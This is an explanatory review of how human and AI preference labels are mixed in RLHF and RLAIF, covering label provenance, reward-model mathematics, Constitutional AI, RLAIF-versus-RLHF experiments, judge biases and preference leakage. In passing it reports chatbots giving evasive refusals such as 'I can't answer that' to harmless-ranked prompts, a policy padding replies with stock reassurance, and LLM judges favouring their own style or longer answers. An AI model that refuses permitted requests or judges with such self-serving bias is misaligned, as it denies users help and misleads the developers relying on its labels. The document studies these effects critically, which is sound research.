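# Tracking the origin of preference labels when human and AI feedback are mixed

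## Preference labels and their origins

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers train language models on large collections of these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to much of what people ask a chatbot, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. At first only people supplied the labels, but language models now supply many of them far more cheaply. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on preference training, that as of 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more and a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

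Many datasets contain both human and AI preference labels. Lambert points out in the chapter *Preference Data* that outsiders do not know the balance between them in the latest models. A label's provenance is the record of who or what made the judgment, with what help, under which instructions, and who checked the result. Whether developers need that record depends on what happens when they train on human and AI labels together, and on what they want the labels for.

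### One pair, from prompt to trained model

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, an open dataset released in March 2025, includes a conversation in which a user is building a small Python program about two programmers who divide jobs by complexity. Jobs above some threshold x go to programmer A and jobs below it go to programmer B. The program has to count the values of x that give each programmer the right number of jobs. In the last message, the user asks to fix a bug by changing "<=" to "<" in one line. On the user's first example, five jobs with complexities 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the function returns 3 with "<=" and the expected 2 with "<".

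Two language models answered a user who had pointed out a mistake in a function. Response 1 reprinted the whole function with the sign changed and thanked the user for the correction. Response 2 gave a single corrected line and a sentence on its effect. Three annotators compared them on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), and all three chose −2. Two of them preferred Response 1 because it gave the complete code. Their ratings don't mean Response 2 was wrong, and one annotator called it technically correct. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be judged better than the alternative shown, so both may be right or both wrong.

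*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how such pairs were made. The coding prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. The team replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from other models, then collected two responses to the last message, each from a different model in a pool of 17. This substitution seems to have affected the Python pair. The user quotes a line beginning `tasks_B =` that appears nowhere in the code above it. Presumably ChatGPT wrote that line, and the annotators saw only the replacement code. Response 2 fixes the line the user quoted, while Response 1 fixes the equivalent line in the code the annotators saw. The annotators might have been less unanimous if they had seen the original conversation.

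Three to five people judged each pair. For coding tasks, they needed work experience in software engineering and were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. They could search the internet but not use LLM tools. For each pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed best. It dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, then averaged the three scores for each of the remaining 40,476 pairs. It trained a reward model on the general, scientific and coding parts, and used that model to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 after tuning.

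### The reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the reward r. The labels contain no such numbers, only comparisons. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the reward model gives Response 1 a reward of 1.5 and Response 2 a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model assigns a 73% probability to an annotator preferring Response 1. Training penalises each label by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 for the label "Response 1 is better" and would be 1.31 for the opposite label. Adjusting the rewards to reduce the total penalty widens the gap between them where labels agree and narrows it where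 labels conflict. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because the penalty depends only on the gap.

The formula has no term for who made the judgement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that standard reward modelling treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. They define the probability on the left-hand side as the share of a population of annotators who prefer A to B. They also explain that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the rewards, the fitted model ranks responses in exactly the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. On this view, reward modelling is a kind of election, and the AI systems that supply labels are additional voters.

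Pooling human and AI labels, or training on both as if they were the same, can produce a reward that matches neither group's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer Response 1, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare responses) picks it 90% of the time, and each source supplies half the labels. Response 1 is then preferred in 75% of the pooled labels, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Human labels alone would give a gap of 0.41, and AI labels alone would give 2.20.

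### RLHF, DPO and RLAIF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the reward model then scores new responses from the policy, which is the language model in training. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, so that the usual objective is to maximise

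E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy, π_base the model before this stage, and KL a measure of how far the two have moved apart. In the ideal case the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger β therefore means a stronger push. With β = 1, the gaps from the pooling example multiply the odds of Response 1 over Response 2 by 1.5 with human labels, 3 with the pool and 9 with AI labels. With β = 2 the factors are 2.25, 9 and 81. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

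Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rearranging the expression for the best policy gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, as (1/β) · log(π/π_base) plus a constant that cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes the result as an implicit reward. The origin of the labels matters no less under DPO, and developers have no separate reward model to examine for its effects.

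Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same pipeline as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a model judges the responses instead of a person. According to Lambert, the term comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. The judge model receives the prompt, a principle and two answers marked A and B. Early systems compared the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, while newer judges usually write out their reasoning before they choose. Zhong and colleagues note that the reward model in the 2022 paper was already trained on a mix of feedback, with AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

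Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. People's errors vary and partly cancel out, whereas an LLM judge tends to err in the same direction each time. The rule is only approximate because human annotators also share habits, such as favouring longer answers.

### What "human" and "AI" leave out

Wang and colleagues accurately describe their dataset as human-annotated, but "human" refers only to the judgment. In the Python pair, people also supplied the user's messages and the instructions, while models wrote both responses and all the earlier replies. Any of these components could have come from either people or models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used models for more of the components. For each pair in their pool, an LLM drafted a guideline for judging that pair, and people checked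 and edited the drafts for a small part of the data.

| Component | Supplied by people | Supplied by models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Users' own conversations (Wang and colleagues) | New prompts that a model writes from seed examples (Lambert) |
| Responses | Answers that people write (Zhong and colleagues) | Answers from two of 17 models (Wang and colleagues) |
| Judgment | Three to five annotators per pair (Wang and colleagues) | An LLM judge (Lambert) |
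| Instructions or principles | Guidelines from the dataset's designers (Wang and colleagues) | A guideline that an LLM drafts for each pair (Liu and colleagues) |
| Check | Manual review by vendors and researchers (NVIDIA) | A reward model's confident agreement with an existing label (Liu and colleagues) |

The components also interact, which is a reason to record them separately. GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it, and Wang and colleagues raise this problem with datasets that use GPT-4 as the annotator. Checking for that bias requires knowing who wrote the responses as well as who judged them. The sample records that NVIDIA prints for its own dataset have fields for the conversation, the two responses, the scores and the annotators' reasons, but none for which model wrote which response. Human feedback raises a similar question. Lambert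 reports that the researcher John Schulman asked whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

The judgment can take several forms. The Python pair has a *human label* because people judged it without AI help, or at least were forbidden to use it. If an LLM judge had compared the two responses and picked Response 1, the pair would have an *AI label*. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues showed their LLM judges similar pairs with human labels before each decision.

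Suppose an annotator asks a chatbot to run both pieces of code, reads the result and then chooses. The choice is an *AI-assisted label*, which a person is responsible for but has made using a model's suggestion or analysis. Liu and colleagues allow this and still consider the process "human annotation". Their protocol tells annotators to have an LLM execute the code when judging whether it is correct. The rules of HelpSteer3-Preference would have prohibited this, so "human labels" can mean different things in different datasets. AI assistance can also change the labels themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on subjective text labelling, found that annotators' labels overlapped more with an LLM's when they had seen its suggestions.

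A *human-verified label* is one that a person has checked and then accepted or changed, whether a human or an AI first proposed it. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) used LLMs to propose tags for 257 research papers, and its human authors then checked the tags against the text of every paper. The software behind the workflow keeps the model's original proposal next to the human correction, so one can count how often the reviewers overruled the model. If only the final labels were kept, one could not tell a careful reviewer from one who accepted every proposal without checking it.

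Teams differ in how much they record about a label's origin. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses only two sets of labels, one human and a larger one from AI, each with its own probability of preferring a given response. An AI-assisted label doesn't fit clearly into either. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a robotics dataset, keeps much more detail. For every sample, it records the source of the annotation, its review status, any reason for rejection and the history of corrections, none of which is specific to robotics.

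### When two labels agree

Suppose an LLM judge had looked at the Python pair and also chosen Response 1. The two labels would be identical as training data, so a reward model would learn the same thing from either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives reasons to think a label's origin can still matter. It distinguishes three views of what annotators' judgments are for that developers tend to conflate.

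On the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and tested prospective annotators for agreement with their own rankings. On this model, an AI label can replace a human one without loss if it matches what the designers would have chosen, which they can check by labelling a sample themselves.

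On the *evidence* model, annotators know something the designers do not, so their judgments give the designers reason to change their minds. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts, such as whether a statement is true, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. On facts, an AI label can serve as well as a human one if the judge is reliable on such questions. But agreement is weaker evidence when the labels have a common source. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which more voters generally provide stronger evidence; the classic form of the theorem assumes that voters err independently. The labels from three annotators who each chose −2 on the Python pair are three pieces of evidence. If all three had asked the same chatbot, their labels would be closer to one piece, and no one could tell this from the scores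 alone.

Coyne accepts labels for community preferences from people with a good sense of what the community thinks, or from members of a pool that represents it. A language model might have a good sense of what the community thinks, but it is not a member, so its label is a prediction about people. Only further labels from people can confirm that prediction.

On the *authority* model, annotators have some standing to decide. Their judgments bind the designers because of who the annotators are, not because they are likely to be right, and Coyne compares them to a small legislature. This model requires that the annotators be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers agree to be bound. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tries to build such panels by lottery with demographic quotas, but acknowledges that quotas are imperfect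 proxies for values. An AI label cannot replace a human one under this model, because predicting the annotators' judgments accurately does not give the AI their authority.

Coyne is slightly more permissive, allowing that when a model applies written principles, its labels may "in some sense" carry authority because the model draws on its training text. That seems hard to reconcile with the paper's own conditions, since nobody selected the writers of that text to represent anyone. The case for AI labels is stronger in the variant where a representative body chooses the principles and a model applies them. The authority then lies with the people on that body, and the model extends their judgment as it might otherwise extend the designers'.

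A label from a human is not always good evidence of what people want. Coyne argues that under the authority model, designers should not validate annotators by how well they agree with one another, because a representative group is partly there to express disagreement. HelpSteer3-Preference removes outlying scores and the pairs with the sharpest disagreement. That is sensible for judging code, but it leaves little basis for treating the labels as representative of a public. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no real preference. In those cases, both the human label and any AI label that reproduces it are weak evidence of what people want.

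The role of a preference label can change from one prompt to the next, even within a single dataset. Whether the Python code runs is a question of fact, but reprinting the whole function is closer to a matter of style, where Coyne thinks the designers are entitled to their own taste. An AI label could serve for both. If the prompt had instead asked who won the 2020 US election, and one answer took a stance while the other declined to, Coyne would want the authority model, and a label from the same AI judge would not be suitable.

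### Recording, weighting and auditing

Developers who mix labels face three decisions that are easy to confuse. One is whether to record origin, and in what detail. They could mark each label as "human" or "AI", or make a separate entry for each component. Developers can record origin without using it, but they have to do so before the label is finished, because a finished label looks the same whoever made it.

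Another is whether to *weight* by origin. In the training loss this takes one extra factor w for the source of each label:

loss = sum over labels of w(source) · log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Pooling sets every w to 1. In the earlier example, counting each human label three times would move the pooled share for Response 1 from 75% to 67.5%, closer to the human figure of 60%. This takes only a trivial code change, but justifying the choice of weight is difficult. If the labels extend the designers' judgment, the weight should depend on measured agreement with the designers, but if they are votes, AI labels should perhaps get no weight.

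The remaining decision is whether to *audit*, which means having someone check the record and the labels against outside evidence, such as fresh human judgments on a sample. Little auditing happens in public. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes the link from training data to model behaviour as largely unaudited, because industrial RLHF is closed. According to Coyne, outsiders should care because a company that credits its model's conduct to independent annotators, while keeping the real decisions for itself, appears to pass on responsibility that it still holds. An audit would also have to cover the people who did the labelling. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the description "human" depends on what two vendors could establish about the working habits of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

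## Experiments that replace human labels with AI labels

Developers would lose little by not tracking each label's origin if reward models learned the same thing from AI labels as from human ones. Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 shaped the debate about whether they do. The studies used models that are now several generations old, and later work has retested only some of their findings.

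### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless chatbot without human labels about harm. People still wrote the rules, 16 short principles that the team chose ad hoc for research purposes.

The team started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. A chatbot already trained to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time following a randomly drawn principle. The team trained a fresh model on the rewrites and used it to produce the pairs for labelling:

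1. The new model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The software draws one of the 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. A separate feedback model receives a few worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B).
4. The software reads off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as its answer, rescales them to sum to one, and stores them as the label.

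The result is a soft label, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. Soft labels worked much better than plain choices. In a variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering. This reasoning usually ended in a clear choice, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label. Someone who knew only that these were AI labels would not know about the clamping, which changed how the policy behaved.

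Bai and colleagues then added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on the combined data, about 57% of which had AI labels. Because models labelled only harm and people labelled only helpfulness, researchers cannot use this dataset to separate the effect of the labeller from the effect of the subject.

To test the policies, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI labels were less harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But when Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only to pick the more harmless response, and they often chose evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told workers that if both replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection.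 Bai and colleagues acknowledge this change in instructions, which put the policy trained on human labels at a disadvantage. Too much training with AI labels also led a policy to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

### The same pairs with different labellers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more direct comparison at Google. They took pairs that humans had already labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label them again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, a small model. The tasks were Reddit summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The dialogue pairs came from Anthropic's earlier human-labelled data.

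Three human raters judged each item. For the first two tasks, they ranked responses from the different policies. For harmless dialogue, they rated each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe. The starting model, which had no training on preference labels, gave harmless responses 64% of the time.

| Measure | Summarization | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
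|---|---|---|---|
| Human-label policy | Beats starting model 73% | Beats starting model 64% | 76% harmless |
| AI-label policy | Beats starting model 71% | Beats starting model 63% | 88% harmless |
| AI-label policy against human-label policy | Wins 50% | Wins 52% | Not compared in pairs |
| Reward model trained on human labels, accuracy on new human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward model trained on AI labels, accuracy on new human labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

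The policies trained on human labels and AI labels did not differ significantly on summarization or helpfulness, but the AI-label policy did significantly better on harmlessness. The human harmlessness labels came from a period when Anthropic's labeling favored evasive replies. Evasive replies would presumably still count as harmless, though, so this does not obviously explain the gap.

Part of both policies' gain over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. Their summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 before training. Lee and colleagues estimated that, with equal lengths, the AI-label policy's win rate would fall from 71% to 59% and the human-label policy's from 73% to 61%. By this estimate, length accounted for more than half of each policy's margin over 50%, but the two policies remained close to each other.

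Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, yet the policies trained with them did at least as well. In another test, the smaller PaLM 2 XS labelled the summarization data and agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. The policy trained with its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with PaLM 2 L. Either many of the extra disagreements did little harm, or the evaluation was too coarse to detect the harm.

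Lee and colleagues also trained a summarization reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone in the same test. The difference was again not significant. They suggested that other ways of combining the two sources might do better.

### Weak teachers and strong critics

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) asked whether AI preference labels were adding much. Developers of open chatbots typically trained them in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the chatbot to imitate answers from a teacher model, often GPT-3.5. They then had a critic model, often GPT-4, compare pairs of answers, and trained the chatbot on the resulting labels with DPO. Because the critic was stronger than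 the teacher, some of the improvement might have come simply from using a better model.

To check this, the team varied the teacher while keeping the prompts the same. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding GPT-4's preference labels could raise a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4's answers without any preference labels worked as well or better for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 was the teacher, its preference labels added little or nothing. The pattern was similar when Claude was both the teacher and the labeler.

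Their explanation is that a critic can only choose among the answers it sees. In a small simulation, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Labelling pairs of the student's answers improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more, because the labelled pairs contained no answers as good as the teacher's.

This objection concerns the value of AI labels compared with imitation. The experiment included no human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback. People may not bother to write the long, detailed answers they prefer to read, so comparing answers can reveal more of what they want than writing them does. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that a stronger critic isn't always necessary. In one of their tests, the policy started from the same checkpoint that scored its responses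 during training, and people still preferred the trained policy's helpful dialogue 66% of the time.

The result is another reason for developers to record who wrote the answers as well as who judged them, because the same critic's labels can look valuable or nearly worthless depending on the writer.

### Retests with newer models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still cites Lee and colleagues' result as evidence that AI labels can match human ones on summarization and dialogue. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with those from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people then compared the trained models, making 250 comparisons for each pairing.

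With DPO, the model trained on probe labels did worse than one trained on the original 50,000 labels, but clearly better than one trained on random labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO designed to fit the labels less aggressively, the model trained on probe labels beat both. The paper attributes the difference to DPO's greater sensitivity to label errors. Although these labels came from a probe rather than an LLM judge, the result suggests that any claim that machine labels are an adequate replacement should name the training method.

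Other recent studies measure how often newer LLM judges agree with people, which takes less compute than training a policy on each set of labels. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared research plans for each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. A majority vote of three LLM judges agreed only 69.2% of the time, although with so few samples the drop may be due to chance.

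*LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot answers, also found limits to voting. The vote of eight off-the-shelf judges matched human labels less well than a single small judge trained on human preferences. The paper points out that more judges do not necessarily give more independent measurements, and voting does not remove a bias that the judges share.

Agreement figures can also overstate how well an AI judge performs. Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement on summaries with an estimated 73–77% among human annotators. But they calculated the 78% only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, which are probably easier. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds a related problem in evaluations of software tasks, such as summarizing code. When human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear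 as good as people or better. A pooled label is steadier than any one rater's opinion, so a judge can agree with it more often than individual raters agree with one another.

Companies' behaviour also suggests the matter isn't settled. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic labels perform comparably. Those studies cover a fairly narrow range of tasks, and Lambert knows of no studies on the balance between human and AI labels across broader domains.

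### Errors that repeat

Two labellers can have the same accuracy and still teach a reward model different things. The noise and bias in Lambert's rule of thumb correspond to what Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, call random and systematic error, terms they borrow from the social sciences. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses an AI judge's systematic error as a fixed term in its reward:

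R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x)

Here R* is the true reward and δ is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers. δ stays the same no matter how many labels the judge produces.

In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the worse answer might be the longer one in 100. Annotators who err at random on a quarter of the pairs choose the better answer about 75% of the time, whether or not the worse answer is longer, so a reward model can learn the right order. A judge that errs only on those 100 pairs, by always choosing the longer answer, is 90% accurate, but a reward model trained on its labels learns to put length before quality whenever the two conflict. Reinforcement learning then encourages the policy to write long, poor answers more often.

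Real annotators' stated preferences can be unstable. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their choices, and LLM judges relied on superficial cues in a similar test. Standard reward-model metrics did not visibly change when labels became unstable in this way, so a developer watching only those metrics would miss the problem.

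Length bias varies between AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in five languages, compares each judge's preference for longer responses with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less.

The order in which a judge sees two summaries is another source of error. Lee and colleagues showed each judge the same pair in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice. PaLM 2 L did this for 18% of pairs and the smaller PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In those cases, the larger model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the smaller model chose the second 99% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found the same problem in newer judges. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order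 reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders of the answers, which removes much of the AI labeler's preference for one position. But if position had decided the label, the average may be near 50% and carry little information about the answers.

A judge's preference for its own writing is difficult to measure, because if its answers are good, an unbiased judge would also rank them highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing the rank each answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from outside judges, after adjusting for position.

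Judges that agree on the attributes of two responses may still weigh those attributes differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined pairs on which 21 LLM judges disagreed about the winner. Agreement was 84.3% on individual attributes of the responses and 49.8% on which response was better overall. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on a small set of disputed cases.

Developers can try to steer a judge through its instructions. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and synthetic data on a fixed budget, instructs its judge to give less weight to polished sentences when comparing summaries. Developers can also correct for a judge's bias statistically if they have some trusted human labels to estimate it from. In either case, they need to know which judge and instructions produced the labels.

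### Preference leakage

A judge model's bias toward its own style can extend to answers that other models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which one model generates training data for a student model and a related model later evaluates that student. The student learns features of the generator's style, and the related judge favors them.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar benchmark with 805 questions.

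To measure leakage, they compared the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the one it got from the other student's teacher. If WR(i, j) is student i's win rate when model j judges, student i's excess is:

(WR(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other one, the score is 24%. With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, and with Qwen students it was 27.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were near zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). All the large scores involved Gemini, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the choice of models.

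Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the data generator and the judge can be related. They may be the same model, one may inherit from the other through training, or they may belong to the same family. The table gives the scores for Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point in each case.

| Relationship | How the experiment tested it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generated the data and judged | 23.6% |
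| Inheritance, same prompts | Models trained on the judges' answers generated the data | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | As above, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

These students had imitated complete answers. When the large models supplied only preference labels and the students learned from them through DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of roughly 53% and 47%. This is the relevant figure for preference labels alone, and it is much less alarming. However, many datasets also contain model-written answers, and developers often train the policy on some of those answers before training it on preferences.

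The leakage is hard for judges to detect. When asked to identify answers from their own students, the three large models did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so their answers contained recognisable features. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic traits cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later test. Leakage also rose with the share of model-written data in the training mix, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

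Recording only that "a model" judged is therefore not enough. To evaluate a policy fairly, developers need a judge unrelated to the models behind the policy's training data, so they must know which models those were. They need the version, because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo belong to the same family but gave different results. They also need to know what the judge was trained on, since inheritance produced almost as much leakage as using the same model. This may be impossible to find out, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

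The identity of the judge also matters because different models can flag the same responses at different rates. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three models check the same responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. The default judge flagged 42.1% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. The study's main comparison came out in the same direction with all three judges, but a developer who switched judges halfway through a dataset could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the responses.

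Preference leakage also casts some doubt on the findings of Sharma and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to compare models that had imitated GPT-4's answers with models trained partly on its preference labels. Li and colleagues found much more leakage from imitation than from preference labels, so GPT-4's preference for its own style may explain some of the advantage of imitation. The evaluation by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem because people chose the winners.

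### What equal win rates can hide

Two policies can have a 50% win rate against each other overall and still perform differently on some kinds of prompts. For example, the AI-label policy could win only 20% of comparisons on a tenth of the prompts and about 53% on the rest. If that tenth consisted of medical questions, the overall win rate would hide the policy's worse performance on them.

Lee and colleagues saw hints of such differences when they read the summaries. The human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details where the AI-label policy did not, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote less fluently. They checked 70 examples and found no significant difference, but that sample is too small to rule one out. Even their full evaluation, with about 2,000 items across all tests, was too small to measure differences on rare prompts precisely. A type of prompt that made up 1% of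 the items would appear about 20 times, and a 50% win rate on 20 comparisons has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

Judges' reliability varies by language, task and criterion. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges gave the same verdict whichever response came first for 73.4% of comparisons in Urdu but only 59.1% in Norwegian. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematical questions and more on programming and writing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports fairly stable agreement about whether a response refuses a request, but much less about whether it is culturally sensitive. In some categories, judges gave the same verdict most of the time, but not much more often than chance would produce. This can happen when nearly all responses are safe, because two judges that call everything safe will agree without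 distinguishing safe responses from unsafe ones.

Averages can also hide differences between people. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) had a model predict which descriptions individual buyers would choose, after showing it some of each buyer's earlier choices. The model was right 61.6% of the time on average, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation reliably. For about a fifth of the buyers, it did no better than a coin toss.

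## Statistical theory of combining biased and unbiased labels

If an AI judge errs in one direction, pooling its labels with some human labels for training dilutes the bias but can leave most of it in place. A method from survey statistics can remove the bias, provided the developer knows which labels came from people and has some pairs that both people and the judge have labelled.

### Why pooling keeps the bias

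In an invented collection of pairs, the two answers differ only in length. People choose the longer answer in 50% of pairs, because some questions deserve a longer answer and others do not. An LLM judge chooses it in 70%. The developer has 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels, on separate pairs drawn at random from the same collection. The pooled rate is

(1,000 × 50% + 9,000 × 70%) / 10,000 = 68%

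Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, in favour of the longer answer. The true gap is 0. AI labels alone would have given 0.85, so the human labels made little difference.

Collecting more of both kinds of label doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 human labels and 900,000 AI labels, the pooled rate would still be 68%. Only the random error would shrink, and it is already small. The current standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is about half a percentage point. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 69%, so the developer would be confident in a wrong estimate.

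Giving human labels more weight reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. If each human label counts 100 times, the rate falls to 51.7%, but the AI labels then have only about 8% of the total weight. With a single weight per source, the rate reaches 50% only if the AI labels are discarded. Schemes that learn a separate weight for each example are more flexible.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

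The correction requires the judge to label the 1,000 human-labelled pairs as well. On those pairs, the judge chooses the longer answer 70% of the time and people choose it 50% of the time, a difference of 20 percentage points. The developer subtracts 20 points from the judge's 70% on the other 9,000 pairs and gets 50%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For a simple average, the estimate is

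average AI label on N pairs − average of (AI label − human label) on n pairs

where N is 9,000 and n is 1,000. The estimate centres on the human rate however poor the judge is. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. They used it to combine cheap information about a whole population with expensive answers from a sample.

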